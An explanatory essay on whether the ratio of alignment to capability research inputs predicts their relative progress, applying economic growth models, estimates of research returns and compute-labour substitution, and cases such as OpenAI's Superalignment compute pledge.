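# Whether research input ratios predict relative progress in alignment and capabilities

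## The argument from research ratios and what it assumes

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on checking that they do. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Often the same companies fund both, using the same pool of engineers and chips, and capability research gets far more resources. Many people infer from this that alignment is falling behind. Their inference rests on an input ratio, which is the people, money or compute (processing time on specialised chips) that go into alignment research, divided by the same input into capability research. Most published counts use a wider category, safety research, which adds interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing and safeguards.

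Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023) made a prominent version of the argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They wrote that humanity is "pouring vast resources into making AI systems more powerful" and far less into safety. They put safety's share of AI publications at 1–3% and described safety research as lagging. The paper also argues that training bigger models will not solve the open safety problems, and that these problems probably will not resolve themselves as systems improve. People who repeat the argument tend to omit this claim, but without it the ratio would matter much less, because capability research might solve the safety problems along the way.

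AI companies have since begun to describe the two fields as being in a race too. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its capability work so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

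### Some current figures

The best recent figure for compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. If everything else counts as capability research, the input ratio of safety to capability compute was roughly 1 to 16. For the part of the research that AI itself carries out, the safety share was about 12%, or roughly 1 to 7.

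Anthropic regards the 6% figure as conservative because it leaves out work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as the compute that runs safety classifiers (the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs). The company added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share does not directly measure total effort. Anthropic published the figure partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

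One 2025 count listed 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, with about 620 full-time-equivalent staff. A curve fitted to the data since 2010 showed staff growing about 21% a year. The count includes only people at organisations its compiler recognised as safety organisations, so it misses much safety work done elsewhere. A commenter roughly estimated growth of 30–40% a year for capabilities, based on OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, growth at other companies, and a doubling of machine learning papers every two years. This estimate is much less reliable, because the company totals also include salespeople, lawyers and safety staff. If both growth rates held, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff would halve every five to ten years.

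### Inputs, outputs and stocks

Suppose two crews are digging wells in neighbouring fields, one with sixteen diggers and the other with one. The number of diggers is the input. The output is the number of metres dug per day, which is a flow because it is measured over time. The depth of the hole so far is a stock, the sum of all the digging to date. A production function gives the number of metres a crew will add today, based on how many diggers it has and how deep its hole already is.

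In research, the inputs are people, money and compute, the output is the new knowledge a field gains in a year, and the stock is all the knowledge it has. Economists write the relationship between them as a formula, but digging a well illustrates why output need not be proportional to inputs. Suppose sixteen people dig a well in one field and one person digs in another. The sixteen get in one another's way in the narrow shaft, and at twenty metres they spend most of the day hauling soil to the surface. Someone who knows only the crew sizes can guess that the larger crew digs faster, though not sixteen times faster. They can't tell who will reach water first, because it may lie five metres down in one field and fifty in the other.

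A worked case appears in Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economist's model of how an AI lab might divide its chips. In Gan's main scenario, halving the share of compute that goes to capability research slows capability progress to 1/√2 of its former pace, or about 71%, where a proportional rule would give 50%. If that square-root rule held for both fields, and they were alike in every other respect, a sixteenfold gap in compute would shrink to a fourfold gap in pace. (That is a large "if", and Gan doesn't make the assumption: safety learning follows a different rule in the model.)

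### Three conclusions from one ratio

People draw at least three conclusions from a lopsided ratio, often together: that alignment is neglected, that it is progressing more slowly than capabilities, and that it will not be ready in time. Each conclusion requires a different extra premise.

Calling alignment neglected is a claim about where the next researcher or dollar should go. The ratio supports that claim only if an addition to alignment would achieve more of value than the same addition to capabilities. Bengio and colleagues have reasons for believing it would, because the stakes are very high and many of the problems have had comparatively little work. But a field can also be small because nobody yet knows how to employ more people in it usefully, and the headcount would be the same in either case. Even so, a ratio like sixteen to one is better evidence for neglect than for anything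 else, since the first people to work on a problem usually add the most.

The claim that one field is progressing more slowly than the other is about output. Inferring it from inputs assumes that both fields turn inputs into progress by roughly the same rule, and that their progress can be measured in a common unit. Suppose one crew deepens a well from 40 metres to 44 while another deepens a well from 2 metres to 3. The first crew has dug four times as much, but its well is 10% deeper and the second crew's is 50% deeper. Which crew is progressing more slowly depends on whether we compare absolute or percentage growth. The same choice is open in research, and alignment knowledge has no agreed unit of measurement.

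The ratio is also less reliable for estimating how much slower one field progresses than for ranking the two. A loose positive correlation between input and progress is enough to rank them, because more input still probably means more progress. A claim like "sixteen times slower" requires a nearly exact relation between compute and research done, and another between research done and knowledge that makes AI safer.

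The forecast that alignment won't be ready depends on how much alignment knowledge safe AI requires and when dangerous systems will arrive, and the research ratio measures neither. Alignment could advance more slowly than capabilities and still be ready in time if it needed less progress. It could also receive equal funding and still be late. METR's estimate is relevant to the arrival date, since faster capability progress brings it nearer whatever share safety receives, but not to how much alignment knowledge is required. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of the problems may need breakthroughs, and that they don't know whether technical work can solve them in time.

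Spelled out, then, the step from a ratio of inputs to a verdict on progress rests on these premises:

1. Progress responds to added effort in the same way in both fields, so that crowding and rising difficulty slow them equally.
2. The input that someone happened to count can stand in for the others. Compute is a poor proxy for staff if the fields use the two in different proportions, and neither buys back the months that a sequence of experiments takes.
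3. Researchers in the two fields are, on average, equally productive.
4. AI systems that do research speed up both fields by the same factor.
5. Work in one field does not advance the other, and whoever did the counting put each project in the right column.
6. The amount of alignment work required is known, including whether it is fixed or grows with the capability of the systems.

The claim about slower progress depends on the first five premises, and the forecast about readiness also depends on the sixth. If a premise is false, the true gap could be narrower or wider than the raw ratio. It would be wider if, for example, capability researchers were more productive than alignment researchers or AI sped up their work more.

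### What a target share would have to assume

The ratio argument usually leads to a demand for a better ratio. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If the rest went to capabilities, one-third would give a funding ratio of 1 to 2. They also described the amount as comparable to capability funding, which would be true only if roughly another third went to work on neither safety and ethical use nor capabilities. Alignment would get only part of the safety money, because their agenda also covers bias, tests for dangerous capabilities and defences against misuse.

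For one-third to be the right number, someone would have to know how quickly money becomes safety knowledge, how much of that knowledge is necessary, and by when. They would also have to explain why the answer is a share at all. Spending on training the leading models was tripling every year when Bengio and colleagues wrote. A constant third of a budget growing at that rate is three times as much money each year, which makes sense if the required work grows along with spending and is hard to justify if the work is a fixed quantity. The ground they actually gave was the stakes. That is a good reason to want a much larger number than the present one, and it doesn't pick out a third. (As a demand to put to companies, a third has the merit that everyone understands it.)

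OpenAI instead pledged a fixed amount of compute. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, which would work on controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined, and promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. If the company's compute grew tenfold, the same chips would make up 2% of the new total. The pledge would be the right size only if that amount were enough for the problem however far capabilities advanced in the meantime, and if compute were what the team lacked.

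There is some evidence on the last point, because the team didn't get the compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its allocation never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, and later described the commitment as one to AI safety generally. daily.dev's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, gives a second-hand figure of 1–2% for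 the share of compute the team received.

The pledge is easy to confuse with another 20% figure from OpenAI. In August 2026, the company said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Because that is the cost of running a safeguard, it does not belong in a comparison of research inputs.

Newer targets are no better justified. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposed that companies give safety a quarter of their compute by the time models reach a set score on a general index of AI capability. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of capital costs that nuclear plants often devote to safety. But engineers already know how to design a nuclear plant's protections, whereas much of the alignment budget would go toward finding out what the protections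 are. ptd offers the number as a precedent to build on and says outright that it would not be enough.

### The optimistic version

The same premises can also support a more optimistic argument. Some writers on AI safety have replied to their pessimistic colleagues that very few people had ever worked on the problem. There were about 150 full-time technical researchers when they wrote, and perhaps five a decade earlier, whereas most major scientific advances took thousands of people. They argued that slow progress was to be expected with so few researchers, so it is weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Bengio and colleagues similarly treat the small amount of past work as a reason to hope that more research may make progress.

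The inference is sound, given its premise. If 150 people would have made equally little headway on a moderately hard problem and a nearly impossible one, their lack of headway isn't evidence of which kind of problem alignment is. This removes a reason for despair, but it leaves the difficulty of alignment as uncertain as before.

A critic from the same community disputed the premise, arguing that companies facing a hard technical problem usually send a few of their best people and support them well, rather than sending ten thousand. On this view, large groups drift towards conformity and whatever is easy to measure, and the field's growth had brought in many more researchers but almost no new research agendas. The reply was that more people try more things, which is why cities produce more inventions than villages. If the critic is right, low headcount doesn't explain why small, talented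 groups made little progress over a decade, so their lack of progress is some evidence that alignment is hard. Which of them is right depends on how much progress each added researcher brings, and how quickly that falls as a field grows.

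## Diminishing returns and the speed of progress

Economists have a standard formula for how much progress each added researcher brings. Charles Jones of Stanford introduced it in 1995 because Paul Romer's leading model of growth fitted the historical data poorly. In Romer's model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers should make technology improve ten times as fast. Over the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew many times over, while productivity growth in the United States held steady or fell.

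Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains the mismatch by two drags on progress: researchers may duplicate each other's work, and new ideas get harder to find as the old ones pile up. With a constant for overall productivity, the formula is:

g = θ L^λ S^(−β)

- g is the growth rate of a field's knowledge, in percent per year.
- L is the current research input. The exponent λ gives the returns to effort: when L rises by 1%, progress speeds up by λ percent. At λ = 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, it raises the pace by only 41%.
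- S is the field's stock of knowledge, and β is how strongly that stock slows further growth. At β = 0.5, a field that has doubled its knowledge grows at 71% of its former rate with the same staff. At β = 3, it grows at an eighth of that rate.
- θ is research productivity, a catch-all for whatever else makes research fast or slow, such as better tools or an easier subject.

In the well-digging example, λ reflects the crowding in the shaft, and β reflects the long haul to the surface. The formula has no term for serial time, the months taken by steps that must be done in sequence, so it implies that enough extra staff could achieve any speed.

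Dividing the formula for alignment (a) by the formula for capabilities (c) gives their relative speed. If the two fields share the same λ and β, it is:

g_a / g_c = (θ_a / θ_c) × (L_a / L_c)^λ × (S_a / S_c)^(−β)

The input ratio is one of three factors here, and the exponent λ changes its size. If the exponents differ between the fields, the input ratio doesn't appear as a separate term, and the comparison depends on absolute numbers. Fields of 100 and 2,000 people would then compare differently from fields of 1,000 and 20,000, although the ratio is 1 to 20 in both cases.

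If alignment has one twentieth of the input, the two fields have equal stocks of knowledge and equal θ, and λ is 0.5 (the square-root rule from Gan's model), then alignment grows at (1/20)^0.5, or about 22%, of the rate of capabilities. If alignment also has only one twentieth of the knowledge, and β is 0.5, its smaller stock multiplies its growth rate by 20^0.5, or about 4.5. This exactly offsets the smaller input, so the two fields grow equally fast.

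The equal rates are percentages, so they are less reassuring than they sound. In absolute terms, alignment adds 5% as much knowledge each year as capabilities does, which matches the ratio of inputs. The example also assumes that a unit of alignment knowledge corresponds to a unit of capability knowledge. Without that correspondence, "equal θ" has no meaning, because the value of θ changes with the unit in which we measure S.

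### When both fields keep growing

Both fields are adding staff, so their relative speed shifts from year to year. Let n be the growth rate of research input. For g to hold steady, the boost from extra researchers has to offset the drag from accumulated knowledge. The first of these, L^λ, grows at the rate λn, and the second, S^β, grows at the rate βg. Setting them equal gives the long-run result:

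g = λn / β

The size of the field has dropped out. What remains is how fast its input grows, multiplied by λ/β, which economists write as r and call the returns to research effort. Size reappears when we solve for the stock of knowledge instead of its growth:

S = (θ / g)^(1/β) × L^(λ/β)

Steady growth therefore depends on how fast inputs grow, while the level of inputs sets the level of knowledge.

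If alignment gets one twentieth of the input that capabilities gets every year, indefinitely, both inputs grow at the same rate. If r is also the same in both fields, their knowledge eventually grows at the same rate too, but alignment has less of it. With equal θ and equal exponents, alignment's stock settles at (1/20)^r of the capabilities stock, which is one twentieth if r is 1. A field with a thousandth of the staff would also eventually grow just as fast, from a much lower level.

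In the long run, then, the trend in an input ratio is better evidence about relative speed than the ratio's size. If r were 1 in both fields and staff kept growing at the rough rates given earlier (21% a year for safety and 30–40% for capabilities), knowledge in each field would eventually grow as fast as its staff, whatever the starting ratio.

"Eventually" can be a long time. Jones worked out how many years a growth rate takes to move halfway to its steady value:

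t = ln((g₀ + g) / g₀) / (βg)

Here g₀ is the starting growth rate and g is the steady-state rate. In an economy where knowledge growth starts at 2% or 4% a year and settles at 1%, the halfway point comes after 7 to 14 years if β is 3, and after 112 to 203 years if β is 0.2.

AI research should approach its steady growth rate faster than that, because βg in the formula equals λn and AI research staff has been growing far faster than the workforce of a whole economy. Convergence is still slow. Suppose the two fields start with equal stocks of knowledge, λ and β are both 0.5, and staff grows 20% a year in both. If capabilities is already growing at its steady rate of 20%, alignment starts at about 4.5% and needs about 17 years to close half the gap. By then capabilities has thirty times the knowledge it began with, and alignment has four times. The growth rates are converging only because alignment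 has fallen so far behind that it still has easier problems left to solve.

If very capable AI arrives within a few years, the steady state is too far off to matter much. Similarly, population growth is the only source of permanent growth in Jones's model, but it explains only about 20% of growth in American incomes since 1950. The rest came from changes that can't go on forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people in research. Giving alignment a larger share of resources would be another such change. It would speed up the field for years or decades and leave it with permanently more knowledge, but the growth rate would gradually fall back.

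### The next researcher and the average one

Suppose 10,000 researchers work on capabilities and 1,000 work on alignment, and 500 new people join each field. The ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. Some people use this kind of arithmetic to defend training programmes for safety researchers, arguing that the balance between the fields would improve even if half the graduates went into capabilities work.

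The effect of the 500 people depends on λ. At λ = 0.5, with everything else equal, they speed up capabilities by about 2.5% and alignment by about 22%. Capabilities was moving faster to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the added progress in absolute terms. By that measure, the alignment recruits still add nearly three times as much as the capabilities recruits. Capabilities nevertheless remains about 2.6 times as fast as alignment, down from 3.2 times before anyone joined.

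The average return in a field is its total progress divided by its number of researchers, and the marginal return is the progress the next researcher adds. In Jones's formula, the marginal return is λ times the average. If λ is below 1, both are higher in a smaller field, which is why neglect can make the next researcher more valuable. But a higher marginal return doesn't show which field is ahead, because a field with one researcher would have a very high marginal return and hardly any progress.

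The smaller field's advantage also disappears fairly easily, and headcounts alone are not enough to tell whether it has. If θ in alignment were about a third of θ in capabilities, perhaps because nobody knew how to attack the central problems, 500 recruits would achieve about the same in either field. If λ were 1, they would achieve the same in both even with equal θ. Jones's formula also permits a λ above 1, which could describe work that only large teams can do well. In that case, the bigger field would gain more from the recruits.

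### Evidence from chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) made the best-known measurements of diminishing returns in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. For each technology, they divided the growth rate of some output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, by the effective number of researchers working on that technology. This ratio, which they called research productivity, fell sharply in almost every case they studied.

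Doubling the density of transistors on computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density still doubled about every two years because companies kept hiring. We can estimate β from these numbers. Twenty doublings multiply density about a millionfold. If λ is 1, growth stays constant only when research effort rises as fast as S^β. With a β of 0.2, a millionfold increase in density requires research effort to rise about 16-fold, which is close to the actual increase in researchers. Jones accordingly puts β for chips at about 0.2.

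He puts β at about 3 for the whole American economy, and the estimates for corn and soybeans are around 6 or 7. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress by deaths from cancer and heart disease, and again found it getting harder. All these values of β assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the same data would give values of β half as large.

Falling research productivity doesn't mean a field is slowing down. *Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes on diminishing returns in research, illustrates this by comparing scientists in 1900 and 2000. If those in 2000 were half as productive but 3.75 times as numerous, science would still produce over 1.8 times as much as in 1900.

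Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviewed the debate that followed and found considerable agreement about what the data show. There is more disagreement about what to call it. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, commenting on the work, questions why percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder". The choice of benchmark matters for chips, because the number of transistors that each researcher's work adds to a chip has risen enormously since the 1970s, while the percentage gain per researcher has fallen. For the whole economy, with β near 3, research gets harder by either measure. A rival explanation for falling output per researcher is that growing fields hire less able people, which would look much like rising difficulty in these data.

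The most useful result for comparing alignment with capabilities is that β varies widely between fields. It is about thirty times as large for corn as for chips. Part of this difference comes from the choice of measure, since measuring chip progress by the square root of transistor density would double β for the same discoveries. Even so, it would be strange to assume that two research fields have the same β without checking.

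Estimates of λ are also uncertain. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled published estimates of how far progress falls short of proportional growth when research resources increase. They concluded that the results varied too widely to assess the size of the effect easily. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, interpreted the pooled evidence as showing fairly strong diminishing returns to extra input. That favours a λ well below 1, which would make the gap in speed narrower than the gap in staff, but it doesn't establish how much narrower.

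### Estimates for AI software

AI software covers the algorithms, training methods and other improvements that get more out of the same chips, so it is a large part of capability research. Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate its r to learn what happens when AI does the research itself. If r is above 1 under full automation, each software improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips.

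The best data come from chess. Developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, test every proposed change and record how much it helps, which gives a long and detailed history of effort and improvement. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises how Erdil and colleagues at the institute used this history to estimate r. They used the number of tests as the research input, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. Their central estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 0.5 to 1.1.

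Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate was above 1 in every case, but the data were very thin. Each estimate compared a single average growth rate for the software with the number of authors publishing on the subject. None was statistically distinguishable from 1, and Epoch AI puts more weight on its estimate for chess. For the American economy, it cites an r of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and gets about 0.25 in its own replication.

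*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25 for software, citing the same research. It calculates this from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.32, and its uncertainty range for β alone spans about a factor of ten.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using evidence from language models. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14. The cost of running a model of a given quality has taken less than 4 months to halve, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for some of that. Forethought chooses 6 months as a compromise between the two estimates, compares this with the growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research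 effort has grown, which implies an r above 1. If software efficiency doubles every 6 months, it quadruples in a year, so research effort would also have to quadruple in a year to bring r down to 1.

This calculation is reasonable, but dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of input gives r exactly only when both have grown steadily for a long time. *Estimating Idea Production* shows that it can mislead when λ is small, and λ could well be small for AI research. The growth rate of input is also uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that counts of papers miss ideas borrowed from other fields, while counts of staff and compute inside companies miss research done outside. And if a growing supply of chips for experiments produced part of the progress, an estimate based on researchers alone overstates their contribution.

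The table shows what some of these values of r would mean for alignment in the long run if alignment always received one twentieth of the input and both fields had the same r, θ and exponents.

| Source of the estimate | r | Alignment's stock as a share of the capabilities stock |
|---|---|---|
| American economy, quoted by Epoch AI | 0.32 | 38% |
| Chess software, Epoch AI | 0.83 | 8% |
| AI software, default in *GATE* | 1.25 | 2.4% |
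| Computer chips, from Jones's β with λ = 1 | 5 | 0.00003% |

The last row describes a state that could lie centuries away, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The middle rows cover the estimates for software, and even these rows differ by more than a factor of three. When r is above 1, the long-run gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in input, which reverses the usual lesson about diminishing returns. At an r of 1.25, the gap in knowledge is about 42 to 1.

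### What this leaves open about alignment

Nobody has measured λ or β for alignment. Estimating the formula's three unknowns, λ, β and θ, requires at least four dated measurements of the stock of knowledge and a record of inputs between them. Random variation means that more measurements are needed. Alignment doesn't yet have even one. A score such as the percentage of safety tests passed couldn't be used without adjustment, because it can't exceed 100%, and the formula is meant for quantities that keep growing exponentially when inputs do.

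The inputs are awkward as well. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field a narrow count of researchers often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. A count of people at dedicated safety organisations is narrow in this sense. It would make the returns to alignment research look lower than a count that also included university researchers working on, say, the reliability of machine learning. Even with good data, Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research input fitted significantly better than a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on progress at all. (The likelier reading is that the data were too weak to show the effect.)

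One argument is that alignment should be making quick early gains. The field is small, few people have looked at most of its questions, and if β is positive, a small stock of knowledge grows quickly in percentage terms. New tools can also open up fresh, easy questions. Cheap gene editing did this for biology, and each new generation of AI models gives alignment researchers new behaviour to study. On this view, the low headcount makes alignment's progress look slower relative to capabilities than it is, as in the earlier example where the two fields grew equally fast.

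The opposing argument is that alignment still lacks foundations. Researchers in a young field may have few established methods and theories to build on. In the formula this would make β negative, at least for a while, so growth would speed up as knowledge accumulates and a small stock of knowledge would be a handicap. If β were −0.2 in both fields and alignment had one twentieth of both the staff and the knowledge, it would grow at about 12% of the capabilities rate, whereas the two rates were equal with a β of 0.5. Jones's model requires a positive β, and economists have good reason to prefer one, since a permanently negative β would make growth accelerate without limit even if the number of researchers stayed constant. But β could still be negative in a field's early years.

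If alignment needs breakthroughs, its progress may also come in jumps. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, and Erdil and colleagues built their statistical models to allow for such jumps. Suppose jumps arrive at random, at a rate proportional to L^λ. With λ at 0.5 and one twentieth of the input, alignment would wait on average about four and a half times as long as capabilities for its next jump, but would still have about an 18% chance of getting one first. We could therefore infer little about such a field's prospects from a few quiet years or one good year.

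Both arguments could be right about different parts of the field. Testing models for bad behaviour has many open questions that a competent engineer can start on straight away, and it probably offers the early easy gains. The argument that foundations are missing is stronger for work on systems much more capable than their overseers, where researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like. Some worry that the methods that make today's models behave well will stop working on such systems. If they are right, testing could progress quickly for years while work on these more capable systems made little progress, and a single headcount for alignment would hide the difference.

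## Staff, compute and time that cannot be compressed

A headcount also leaves out how much compute each researcher has. The growth formula in the previous section has a single term, L, for all research inputs, but teams combine people with compute, and two fields can do so in very different proportions. In the week that Anthropic measured, safety got about 1 unit of research compute for every 16 that went elsewhere. Suppose the company had one safety researcher for every five other researchers. (This staff ratio is invented.) Safety would then look about three times better supplied by headcount than by compute. To predict how fast each field moves, we need a rule for combining the two inputs.

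### Two rules for combining people and chips

The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas form, which takes its name from a mathematician and an economist who fitted it to American manufacturing in the 1920s. With L now standing for staff alone and K for compute, it is:

effective input = L^(1−γ) × K^γ

The exponent γ is the weight on compute. If γ is 0.45, 1% more compute raises effective input by 0.45%, and 1% more staff raises it by 0.55%. Effective input replaces L in the growth formula, where λ still allows for duplicated work.

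This form has an odd property. An extra 1% of staff is always worth 0.55%, even in a lab with a million researchers and one chip, so enough people can make up for any shortage of compute. The CES form (for "constant elasticity of substitution") drops that assumption:

effective input = [(1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ) + γ K^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. At σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, just as a crew with one shovel per digger digs no faster when it adds a digger without a shovel.

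The limit is easiest to see at σ = 0.5, where the formula simplifies to 1 / ((1−γ)/L + γ/K). If staff and compute both start at 1 and only staff grows, the staff term shrinks towards zero but the compute term, γ/K, stays at 0.45. Effective input can therefore never pass 1/0.45, or about 2.2 times its starting level.

| Staff, with compute unchanged | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
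| 4 times | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 24 | 2.2 |

With four times the staff, the values in the three columns are so close that they would be hard to distinguish using noisy data. With a hundred times the staff, the value in the first column is nearly six times the value in the third.

### What faster staff are worth to capability research

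In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt puts numbers on the exponents for capability research. Anthropic had reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from its model Claude Mythos Preview, based on a staff survey. Greenblatt doubts that the gain was that large, but works out what would follow if everyone at the company did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. He assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute unchanged, algorithmic progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He estimates that only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't speed up. Overall progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

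He isn't confident in these exponents. He finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. With 0.7 on labour, the same fourfold speed-up makes overall progress 2.1 times as fast, and with 0.3 it makes it 1.3 times as fast. To double the pace of overall progress, staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast in the first case and 21 times as fast in the second. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. If the company meant the same thing by productivity as Greenblatt does, its estimate implies a labour exponent of only about 0.25.

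Labour in this formula means how fast researchers work, but a research ratio measures their number. Greenblatt distinguishes the two because he thinks quadrupling the number of employees is worth much less than making the existing ones four times as fast. New employees have to divide up the work and coordinate with one another. So an exponent of 0.55 is probably too high for headcount.

### How well anyone knows the exponents

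Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes, and this method gave a σ of 2.58. But the leading models were also growing, so an experiment at close to their size took more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments of that size a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate of σ was about zero.

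The estimates rest on 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered their first estimate to 0.89, which is just within the range for complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

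Company budgets provide another way to estimate the exponents. If a company minimises the cost of its research, each input's exponent equals that input's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models, which is close to Greenblatt's low alternative for the labour exponent. If companies misjudge which inputs they need, their spending shares still show what they believe they need.

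This method may not carry over to alignment, because safety teams rarely get to choose between another researcher and more chips at market prices. Company leaders ration the chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept asking for compute and not getting it, so its budget would have looked like that of a team whose research needed very little compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Under Cobb-Douglas with Greenblatt's exponents, and ignoring duplicated work, the answers should be about 46%, 37% and 100%. Much lower answers to the first two questions, with the same answer to the third, would suggest that researchers and compute are complements. Asking the managers of alignment teams the same questions would take very little effort.

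### When the two ratios disagree

At the imaginary company above, alignment has one-fifth of the staff that capabilities has and one-sixteenth of the compute. (For simplicity, all its safety work counts as alignment here.) Assume that the two fields would move equally fast if they had equal staff and equal compute, and leave duplicated work aside. Under Cobb-Douglas, alignment's relative speed is then:

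g_a / g_c = (1/5)^(1−γ_a) × (1/16)^(γ_a)

where γ_a is alignment's compute exponent. Nobody has measured it, so the values in the first column below are assumptions. The last column shows the effect of raising safety's share of a fixed compute budget from 6% to 25%, the share in one of the proposals described earlier, with no change in staff.

| Assumed γ_a | Alignment's speed relative to capabilities | Alignment's speed-up from a 25% compute share |
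|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 1.3 times |
| 0.45 | 12% | 1.9 times |
| 0.7 | 9% | 2.7 times |

Changing the exponent doesn't change relative speed much, because relative speed always lies between the two input ratios, here one-sixteenth and one-fifth. If the staff and compute ratios were equal, the exponent wouldn't affect relative speed at all. The exponent has more effect on the value of extra chips. At the top of the table, quadrupling alignment's compute makes the field a third faster, and the money might do more good if spent on salaries. At the bottom, the same increase nearly triples the field's speed.

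All this changes if staff and compute are complements in alignment. With σ at 0.5 and γ_a at 0.45, doubling the number of alignment researchers at this company would speed up their field by only about 16%, rather than the 46% that Cobb-Douglas gives, because the new researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

Alignment experiments may also be worth running only on models close in size to the largest, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, a fixed set of chips that could run 100 such experiments this year could run about 22 next year and 5 the year after. In that case, it makes sense to promise alignment a share of compute, but not a fixed quantity as OpenAI did. If results from small models also hold for large ones, a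 fixed quantity keeps much more of its value.

### Steps that must follow one another

Every formula so far allows progress at any speed, given enough people and chips. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has argued that some alignment work can't be sped up without limit this way. He compares it to Einstein's work on general relativity, which seems to have needed one person thinking for years. The discussion thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* treats such work as the main bottleneck in alignment theory and invites ideas for dividing it up, while acknowledging that this may be impossible.

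In a toy model from Soares, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, and each step in a chain has to wait for the one before.

Twenty people, sensibly organised, would need 50 years for all this, and forty would need 25. Four hundred would also need 25, because the others would finish the divisible work in the first five years and then wait twenty more for the four people on the chains. In the growth formula, λ is 1 up to forty people and 0 after that.

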